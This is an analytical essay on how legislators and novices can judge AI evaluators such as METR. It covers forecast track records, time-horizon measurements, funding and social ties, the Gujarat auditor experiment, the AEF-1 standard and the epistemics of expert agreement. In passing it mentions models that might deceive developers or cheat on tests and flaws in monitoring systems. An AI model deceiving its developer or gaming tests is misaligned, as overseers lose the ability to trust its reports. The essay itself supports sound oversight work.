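Huang compared a community of scientists who relied only on their own tosses with one whose members also moved towards the opinions of colleagues with the best records. The second community was less accurate, and its members' standing was a worse guide to their accuracy, because they settled too early on the opinions of a few.

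The simulation gives novices a reason to prefer records of judgements that evaluators formed independently. If smaller evaluators adopted METR's conclusions because METR had often been right, their own records would partly measure METR's skill. Coin tosses are much simpler than research, though, and the simulation does not show that novices should ignore records.

### Which claims anyone can check later

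Evaluators make several kinds of claim about AI systems, and time settles some of them much better than others.

| An evaluator's claim | What could settle it | Can a novice score it later? |
|---|---|---|
| By December, some model will complete software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours | The result of an agreed test | Yes, if the test is still in use in December |
| Someone will use this model to break into a network within a year | A break-in, or a year without one | Yes, if break-ins come to light |
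| The developer's monitoring system has a flaw | The developer confirms the flaw | Only if the developer does so publicly |
| This model cannot break into networks | A break-in would refute it, but nothing would prove it | Only if it is wrong |
| This model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Hardly anything, since even a catastrophe could have been unlikely | Practically never |

Suppose Ashdown puts the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year at 0.1%, and Birch puts it at 10%, a hundred times higher. If the year passes without a catastrophe, Ashdown gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and Birch 90%, so the likelihood ratio in Ashdown's favour is only 1.11. After five such years it would be only about 1.7. METR has published reviews of developers' risk reports since October 2025, and any conclusion in them that a catastrophe is unlikely will be just as hard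 to score.

Warnings are also hard to judge because a good one may prevent the event it predicts. Birch warned about four earlier models, three of which were never released. The legislator cannot tell whether the developers held those three back because of Birch's warnings, which may then have prevented serious harm, or for commercial reasons, in which case Birch may have been wrong all three times.

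### METR's record on time horizons

METR has published a series of dated measurements that outsiders can compare with later data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do timed software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes humans two hours in much less time.

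In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave new estimates for 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some models' estimates changed a good deal, with one version of GPT-4 falling from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and GPT-5 rising from 138 minutes to 214. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide.

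Later data confirmed that growth was rapid, but it was faster than the original trend. The best horizon in early 2025 was about an hour. At the original rate of doubling every seven months, it would have reached about three hours by February 2026. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end was above the original trend.

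People following the data could have predicted some of this. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with about 185 for 2024. The post also noted that a much faster scenario, in which models might have reached eight hours by that August, had not happened.

Outsiders have also checked METR's methods. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They did not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. A rise in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. They also noted that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks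 and used an expert's figure instead.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in those human times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A novice can therefore trust METR's figures for the pace of growth more than its figure for any one model. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, that might affect the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

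Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exceed what AI achieves in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times what OpenAI found inside the company and 41 times what Google found. Naam got the extrapolated figures by converting scores on another index into METR's units, so the gap may come partly from the conversion. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. METR's record is good evidence that it can measure performance on self-contained software tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether a model would deceive its developer.

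### A forecast that is hard to score

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a value between about 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

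Both guesses are hard to check against METR's figures. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and a figure from a different set of tasks would not measure quite the same thing. Cotra had given a date, a number and a range, and publicly admitted an apparent error within two months, but a novice still cannot tell which of the two guesses was better.

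METR changed its tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

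Anyone with the right equipment can run a program to see whether it works, but an outsider would need some of the expertise of METR's researchers to know whether they were right to reject those evaluations. METR has good reason to test judgement, which matters a great deal in AI research, but novices will find the results harder to score. They are even less able to score METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed.

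### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose Ashdown has now approved 20 systems and none has caused a serious incident. If a fraction r of the systems it approves go on to fail, the chance of 20 approvals without a failure is (1 − r)²⁰. When r is 14%, that chance is about 5%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out failure rates above about 14%, but it is compatible with any lower rate. For n approvals without a failure, the limit is:

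highest compatible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Approvals without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the record, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An evaluator would need to approve 299 systems without a failure to show that its failure rate was below 1%, which would take about 15 years at 20 approvals a year. If one of the systems failed, the evaluator would need 473 approvals. Evaluator models are easier to score because researchers can test them on thousands of transcripts with known faults.

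Even a low failure rate may mainly reflect how few dangerous systems the evaluator was given. Suppose only 2% of the systems that developers submit are dangerous, and that every dangerous system causes a visible incident once it is in use. An evaluator that approved everything would have a 67% chance of making 20 approvals without a failure. A strict evaluator that wrongly approves 10% of dangerous systems would have a 96% chance. The clean record is only about 1.4 times as likely with the strict evaluator, so it is only slight evidence that an evaluator is strict.

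These calculations also assume that future systems resemble past ones, but AI models change too fast for that. A test adequate for models with a one-hour horizon may miss what a model can do in a day, and no number of successes with the earlier models would reveal the gap. METR's older tasks gave usable measurements for years before models became too capable for them. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a test of the earlier time-horizon trend against models measured later, but cautions that such a test cannot confirm the trend's future path.

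### How to make a record look better than it is

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the outcomes of ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one person will have a perfect record by luck. If a newspaper then profiles that person as a forecaster who predicted everything correctly, its readers learn about the ten correct answers but not about the other 1,023 people. If each question had ten possible answers, it would take ten billion people guessing at random to expect one perfect record. This is why Goldman's examples of the doctor and the moon landing are much more convincing.

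A single evaluator can get a similar result by making many forecasts and publishing only the ones that come true. METR limits this with a policy of publishing each time-horizon estimate it can stand behind once the model is public. METR still decides which models to measure and which estimates are good enough, and it tells readers not to treat its figures as a complete record. It has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. It attributes such gaps mainly to limited capacity, which is plausible, but readers cannot check whether that explains each one.

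Evaluators can also protect a record by being vague. If Ashdown wrote that a model "may pose elevated risks in some settings", no later event could prove it wrong. Ashdown could also accept only easy cases, such as small models from cautious developers. It might then collect 299 approvals without a failure, but the legislator would learn almost nothing about how it would handle the most capable model in the world.

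### Keeping an honest score

Evaluators could prevent most of this by registering their claims in advance. Each entry would state the event, the deadline, the evaluator's probability and the person who will decide whether it happened. Cotra's forecast suggests adding a rule for what happens if the test changes. An evaluator bound by confidentiality could leave a sealed copy with a regulator, who would open it once the information was no longer sensitive.

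A register is only useful if it is complete. Evaluators would have to announce each assessment when they began it and later publish the result, including any claims that proved wrong or that nobody could settle. An evaluator that announced 30 assessments and reported on 18 would have to explain the other 12.

Someone other than the evaluator should score its track record, because an evaluator that scores itself can decide every unclear case in its own favor. Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyse METR's work without its cooperation because METR had published the data. Scoring forecasts of incidents takes much less skill than such a reanalysis. Suppose Ashdown registers a 5% chance that a model will break into a network within a year, and Birch registers 60%. On Huang's version of the Brier score, where higher is better, Ashdown would score about 0.10 and Birch 0.84 if the model broke in. If it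 didn't, Ashdown would score almost 1 and Birch 0.64.

One result like this would prove little, but the legislator could compare the two evaluators' average scores over 50 such forecasts. Both would have to answer the same questions, so that neither could gain by choosing easy ones. Each would also have to submit answers before seeing the other's. The legislator would still have no score for the evaluators' claims about catastrophes. Relying on the better forecaster for those claims means assuming that skill at predicting ordinary incidents carries over to events that have never happened.

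## Whether an evaluator is independent, and whether outsiders can tell

Few evaluators have a track record that anyone else has scored, so they often ask the public to trust them because they are independent of the developer. Independence is easier to check than accuracy, but an evaluator can be independent in one way and not in another. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies but cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

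### How an evaluator can depend on a developer

| Tie | How it could soften a report | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The evaluator wants the next contract | The contract, if either side announces it |
| Being chosen | The developer picks someone it expects to be lenient | Who got the work, but seldom who else wanted it |
| Access that the developer can withdraw | The evaluator avoids giving offence | The terms, if the evaluator publishes them |
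| Equity | A bad report would lower the value of the evaluator's shares | Shareholdings that the evaluator discloses |
| Future jobs | Staff hope that the developer will hire them | Moves that have already happened, but not talks in progress |
| Friendship | Staff do not want to embarrass people they like | Marriages and shared offices, sometimes |
| Shared beliefs | Evaluator and developer overlook the same dangers | What people have written and who funds them |

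Disclosure rules can cover financial ties fairly well because payments leave records. They are less effective for friendships and shared beliefs, which leave few records and which the people involved may not consider conflicts of interest. An evaluator who has nothing to disclose may therefore have no ties, or may have only undocumented ones.

Levy doubted that novices could use this cue because, even when a tie is public, outsiders usually can't see how it affected a report. Measuring the effect requires comparing what evaluators reported with the truth, as economists managed to do for factory pollution in India.

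### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant in the study normally chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant (the most common kind) would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

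Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants, they put 233 under reformed audits at random for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
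- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked 20% of the readings, by arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where a reading would attract little attention.

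Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. These figures also allow a rough estimate of the auditors' false-pass rates, which novices can rarely learn.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Additional readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
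| Implied false-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a breach. If they sometimes did, the actual false-pass rates were higher. Under the old system, a clean report had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, so a regulator learned very little from it. Under the reform, the ratio was about 7.

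The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under reform was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because a truthful report exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

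### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant in the reformed group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one of these changes would have done much alone. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won business, and without back-checks auditors could have kept the extra pay without improving their audits.

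Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later than the other reforms. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

Some audit firms worked under both the old system and the reform at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reform. The reform therefore did more than attract more honest auditors. A novice would have learned more from knowing who had hired and paid an auditor than from knowing the auditor's name.

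Inspectors who were independent of the plants achieved little without penalties. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by Duflo and colleagues, describes extra inspections by recently retired staff of the regulator, which raised the usual number from two a year to four. In preliminary results, the extra inspections led to more citations for violations but did not significantly reduce pollution. The researchers think this was because a citation was still several steps from a penalty.

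Of the cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random and companies may have picked the better drugs. If the drugs were equally good and the nonprofit studies were right, company funding eliminated 33 of every 38 unfavourable conclusions. A reader who began 62% confident that a drug did not deserve an unfavourable conclusion would then be only 65% confident after a company-funded study did not reach one. The Gujarat experiment does not depend on such assumptions, and shows that changing auditors' terms changes what they report.

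Nobody has run such an experiment on AI evaluators. It would be harder to do, because no instrument measures the true probability that a model will deceive its developer, whereas a second team in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that professional standards alone will keep an evaluator honest, since Gujarat's auditors had such standards and most would probably have said they were independent.

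### Who pays AI evaluators

METR relies mostly on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, developers give it free use of their models ("significant free tokens", in METR's words) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped doing this, METR's work would become more expensive.

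Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach to payment. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it accepts no grants or investments from those organisations outside the contracts. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

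These rules are sensible, but an evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result can still be influenced if its next contract does. Plants in Gujarat could punish an honest auditor by hiring someone else. METR, which has no fee to lose, could still lose its access. The experiment changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen, so it cannot show how an unpaid evaluator would behave if the developer still chose it.

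Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this standard, even though Anthropic pays for its work, because a firm of that size could survive losing one client. But the managers who run Accenture's new evaluation business would have a lot to lose, and the public would read their reports.

METR has also disclosed non-financial ties. In a passage that Gyges quotes, it said that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

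Embedding evaluators in a company may strengthen these ties. The METR staff who began work at Anthropic in October use the company's equipment and workspace, EconoTimes reports, so they will see its employees often. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate when they worked on better terms, which is more hopeful, but they visited each plant for only about three days a year.

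### The attack on evaluators' links to effective altruism

Other critics worry about what evaluators believe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think AI could cause a global catastrophe. In September, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the movement and to the companies they would be overseeing. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

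Curi gives two examples of personal ties. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. By that account, he was not on the board while OpenAI was under investigation, but the reply does not establish whether he was already discussing the post.

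The funding is also concentrated. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, and argues that many of them grew with money from effective altruists. Staff and board members move between the organisations. One METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman is an advocate who dismisses warnings that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", but anyone can check the names on the websites he cites.

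The two accusations suggest opposite biases. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends at Anthropic might play it down. We can't assume these biases cancel out, because nobody knows how strong either one is. They could also combine, making an evaluator severe on most developers but gentle with one that shares its beliefs.

The critics also have interests. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, and strong outside evaluators would make that position harder to defend.

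AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to judging its models. They have a point. An evaluator with many friends at a developer might find 90% of unsafe systems but keep quiet about a third of those it finds. It would then report 60% of unsafe systems, for a false-pass rate of 40%. A stranger to the industry who finds only 40% of unsafe systems but reports them all has a false-pass rate of 60%, so a regulator would do better to rely on the evaluator with friends. But the regulator can see only the friendships, not how skilled either evaluator is or how often it keeps quiet, and would probably choose the stranger.

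### AEF-1 and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for independence called AEF-1, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers more specific points, such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

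In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the checklist's employment question covers only the present. A tester could have left the developer last month, or have an offer from it, and still answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, and *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job but the checklist correctly recorded that nobody was working for both. METR disclosed the talks in the assessment, but someone who read only the checklist would have missed them.

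The rule about control also would not expressly stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that assessed OpenAI, its competitor. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in in April 2025 and OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In American cardiology, by comparison, guideline panellists with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

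The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover most of these cases. But it lets evaluators decide which conflicts are relevant, and they are the least likely to recognize their own.

The forum's members and allies want stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

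- Frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak to the company's board directly. Companies could redact material only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or privacy.
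- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees.

Of the letter's conditions, secure funding is the most similar to Gujarat's central fund, because it would let an evaluator offend a developer without going bankrupt. But the letter does not specify who would provide the money, and it allows a developer to choose its own evaluators and pay them a fee. It also has no specific rule about evaluators' future jobs, though a general duty to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts could cover them. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies embedded more evaluators. Their interest is a reason to examine the conditions closely, though most of the conditions would restrict evaluators or expose them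 to criticism.

### How to look independent

Suppose a developer wants a lenient evaluator that the public will consider independent. It can get one, called Ashdown here, without paying it. One of the developer's early investors donates to Ashdown, which can still truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies. The developer gives three evaluators a short trial project each and invites back only Ashdown, the most lenient. During the next evaluation, one of the developer's managers mentions a job opening at the company to Ashdown's lead tester, who can still truthfully write that nobody on the team works for the developer.

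The report includes a full page of accurate disclosures. Ashdown's staff may even be sincere, since the developer only had to select people who already agreed with it. A legislator who read the disclosures would find nothing wrong and might trust Ashdown more than a competitor that had disclosed a fee.

There is no evidence that an AI developer has done all of this, but the example shows why a long list of rules can reassure people without protecting them. Bak-Coleman gives a similar example of an invented founder who gives his shares to his sister, starts an evaluator with money from the investor's charity, and accepts a job from the developer while assessing it. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this. Gujarat's limit of three years per auditor had the same weakness, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

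A novice could ask better questions than whether the evaluator is independent, such as who else the developer considered, who turned down the work, whether the developer invited back the last evaluator to publish a damaging report, and where that evaluator's testers worked two years later. These questions have factual answers that require no knowledge of AI, although some answers only become available after the current evaluator's report has had its effect.

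### The OpenAI dismissals

Even an independent evaluator needs people inside the company to talk to it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

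The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need the policy, the messages and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. The public has none of these, so it has little reason to be confident in either account.

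The effect on evaluators depends only partly on who is right. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for talking to METR, they will say less, and METR may not know what they left out. The open letter, published three weeks earlier, calls for "candid and direct" conversations between evaluators and staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators.

### When a finding goes against the evaluator's interest

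A conflict of interest does not make every report from an evaluator worthless. Say that Ashdown gives its clients the benefit of almost every doubt. It fails 30% of unsafe systems and only 1% of safe ones, so it passes 70% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones:

likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.99 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.4

likelihood ratio of a fail = 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30

The ratio for a fail measures how much more likely a fail is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. A regulator who starts out 80% confident that a system is safe should be 85% confident after a pass from Ashdown. After a fail, the regulator should be 88% confident that the system is unsafe. A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass because Ashdown would hardly ever disappoint a client without good reason.

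Birch, whose donor campaigns for stricter regulation, might have the opposite bias. If it passes 30% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones, a safe system is 30 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, but an unsafe system is only about 1.4 times as likely to fail as a safe one. A pass from Birch would make the regulator more than 99% confident that the system is safe, while a fail would raise the chance that it is unsafe from 20% to just 26%.

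These calculations assume that the regulator knows which way an evaluator leans. If the evaluator seemed equally likely to have Ashdown's bias or Birch's, a pass and a fail would each have a ratio of only about 1.8. Someone who has heard both that METR is too friendly with Anthropic and that its staff are too frightened of AI is in roughly this position. A known bias can therefore be less of a problem than one whose direction is disputed, which is a good argument for disclosing a conflict of interest even when the evaluator can't remove it.

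The reasoning also assumes that the unwelcome finding harms the evaluator in some way. If Ashdown criticised the wording of every client's report, sound or not, its criticism would have a ratio of 1, though it would make Ashdown look tough. METR's objection to Anthropic's February risk report was more substantial. Because METR raised it while depending on Anthropic for information, it deserves more weight than the same objection from a campaigner. But METR's donors presumably value an evaluator that finds fault, and METR kept its access, so the objection may have done METR very little harm.

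## When agreement among evaluators counts as evidence

A regulator who suspects that an evaluator is biased can check whether others reached the same verdict. American courts have relied on this kind of agreement since 1923, when they began admitting scientific testimony only if the principle behind it had gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that rule in 1993 but kept general acceptance as one of four criteria. Goldman recounts this history but argues that a novice who simply counts experts can go badly wrong.

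### The guru and the rumour

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but a novice who already knows what the guru thinks learns nothing from hearing a follower repeat it. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four passed it on without checking.

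To show why, Goldman splits the likelihood ratio of two concurring opinions into two parts. For two evaluators who both pass a system:

likelihood ratio of both passes = [P(first passes | safe) ÷ P(first passes | unsafe)] × [P(second passes | first passed, safe) ÷ P(second passes | first passed, unsafe)]

The first bracket is the weight of the first pass alone, and the second is what the second pass adds. A second evaluator who blindly follows the first passes everything the first passed, safe or not, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and two passes count as no more evidence than one.

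Suppose each evaluator passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and a regulator initially thinks a given system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Out of 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe systems, the first evaluator passes 900 safe ones and 300 unsafe ones, so a system it passes has a 75% chance of being safe. If the second evaluator works independently, it passes 810 of those 900 and 90 of those 300, so a system that both pass has a 90% chance of being safe. If the second evaluator instead copies the first, it passes all 1,200, and the chance stays at 75%.

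A second evaluator can add no evidence even if it sometimes disagrees with the first. If it endorses 80% of the safe systems that the first evaluator passed and 80% of the unsafe ones, it endorses 720 safe systems and 240 unsafe ones. 75% of the systems it endorses are then safe, the same share as among the first evaluator's passes. Goldman calls such an evaluator a "non-discriminating reflector". In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett describes a student who rolls a die for each question and copies a classmate's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but anyone who has seen her answers learns nothing more about the right answers from his.

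Most real pairs of evaluators fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second evaluator runs its own tests but borrows some of the first's methods. Once the first has passed a system, the second passes it 95% of the time if it is safe and 60% if it is not.

| What the second evaluator does after a first pass | Passes safe systems | Passes unsafe systems | Chance the system is safe after two passes |
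|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the verdict | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Agrees 80% of the time regardless | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Runs its own tests with some borrowed methods | 95% | 60% | 83% |
| Works independently | 90% | 30% | 90% |

The evaluators in the bottom row are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether a system is safe, learning one evaluator's verdict does not help us predict the other's. They still agree on about 70% of the 2,000 systems because both are fairly accurate, so frequent agreement does not prove copying. Copying would show up as shared mistakes, but a novice cannot tell which verdicts are mistakes.

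A novice can sometimes find out how the second expert reached a conclusion. Goldman describes two ways of reaching it that make the second expert's agreement additional evidence. The second expert may work independently of the first, for example by running a separate experiment, or may listen to the first expert's reasons and look for objections that the first never considered. Either way, the second expert had a chance to catch an error.

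Goldman also warns against siding with the majority when experts are divided. A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. He would not expect a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists just because the creationists outnumbered the scientists.

### Coady's objection

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can add weight. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this with his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people believe the forecaster because they know how often the forecasts come true, their agreement gives a newcomer more reason to expect cold weather. They may be good judges of forecasters even though none of them can predict the weather.

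In a later book, Coady applies the argument to climate change, and Alexandra (2014), reviewing the book, finds the argument persuasive. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, their acceptance would still count as evidence, because they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

Coady is right about such cases. Suppose the regulator thinks Ashdown is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful Ashdown would pass 10% of unsafe systems and a careless one 50%, which averages to the same 30% as before. Either would pass 90% of safe systems. Another organisation inspects Ashdown's methods without testing the system itself. It endorses Ashdown's verdict 90% of the time if Ashdown is careful and 30% if Ashdown is careless. Since most wrong passes come from a careless Ashdown, the organisation endorses 40% of wrong passes, compared with 60% of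 correct ones. Its endorsement raises the regulator's confidence that the system is safe from 75% to 82%, almost as much as the partly borrowed tests did.

But this example also fits Goldman's formula, because the organisation is more likely to agree with Ashdown when Ashdown is right. Coady has shown that people who defer to an expert can still be discriminating, and the derivation still holds. As Barnett points out, the added weight in such cases comes from the favourable assessment of the source. If the regulator had already known that Ashdown was careful, the pass alone would have justified 90% confidence and the endorsement would have added nothing.

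Three organisations endorsed Ashdown's report after reading its summary. Their endorsements might deserve some weight if they knew Ashdown's methods well enough that they would have refused to endorse careless work. But if all three relied on the same inspection, their endorsements would count as one.

Coady makes a similar case for rumours. People tend not to repeat stories they find implausible, so a rumour that has spread widely has passed many informal checks. Alexandra objects that a group may find a story plausible because it fits the group's false beliefs, as when medieval Christians spread the blood libel against Jews. But workplace rumours tend to be accurate, because colleagues have a stake in the truth and some of them know the facts. A rumour among a developer's engineers that a model cheats on its tests may therefore deserve more attention than the same rumour on social media,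 though someone still has to check it.

### Levy on healthy dependence

Levy accepts that agreement between independent experts is evidence, but doubts that outsiders can tell how independent experts are. Even in good science, experts rely heavily on one another. Co-authors typically cannot repeat one another's work. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and would doubt a new hypothesis that conflicted with it. Scientists also dismiss whole lines of research because others in their field have abandoned them. The right amount of deference differs between fields, and Levy thinks only specialists can judge it.

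Dissenters can exploit this. Climate sceptics accuse the experts who disagree with them of groupthink, rather than denying that those experts are the majority. A layperson who knows that scientists rely heavily on one another cannot easily answer the charge.

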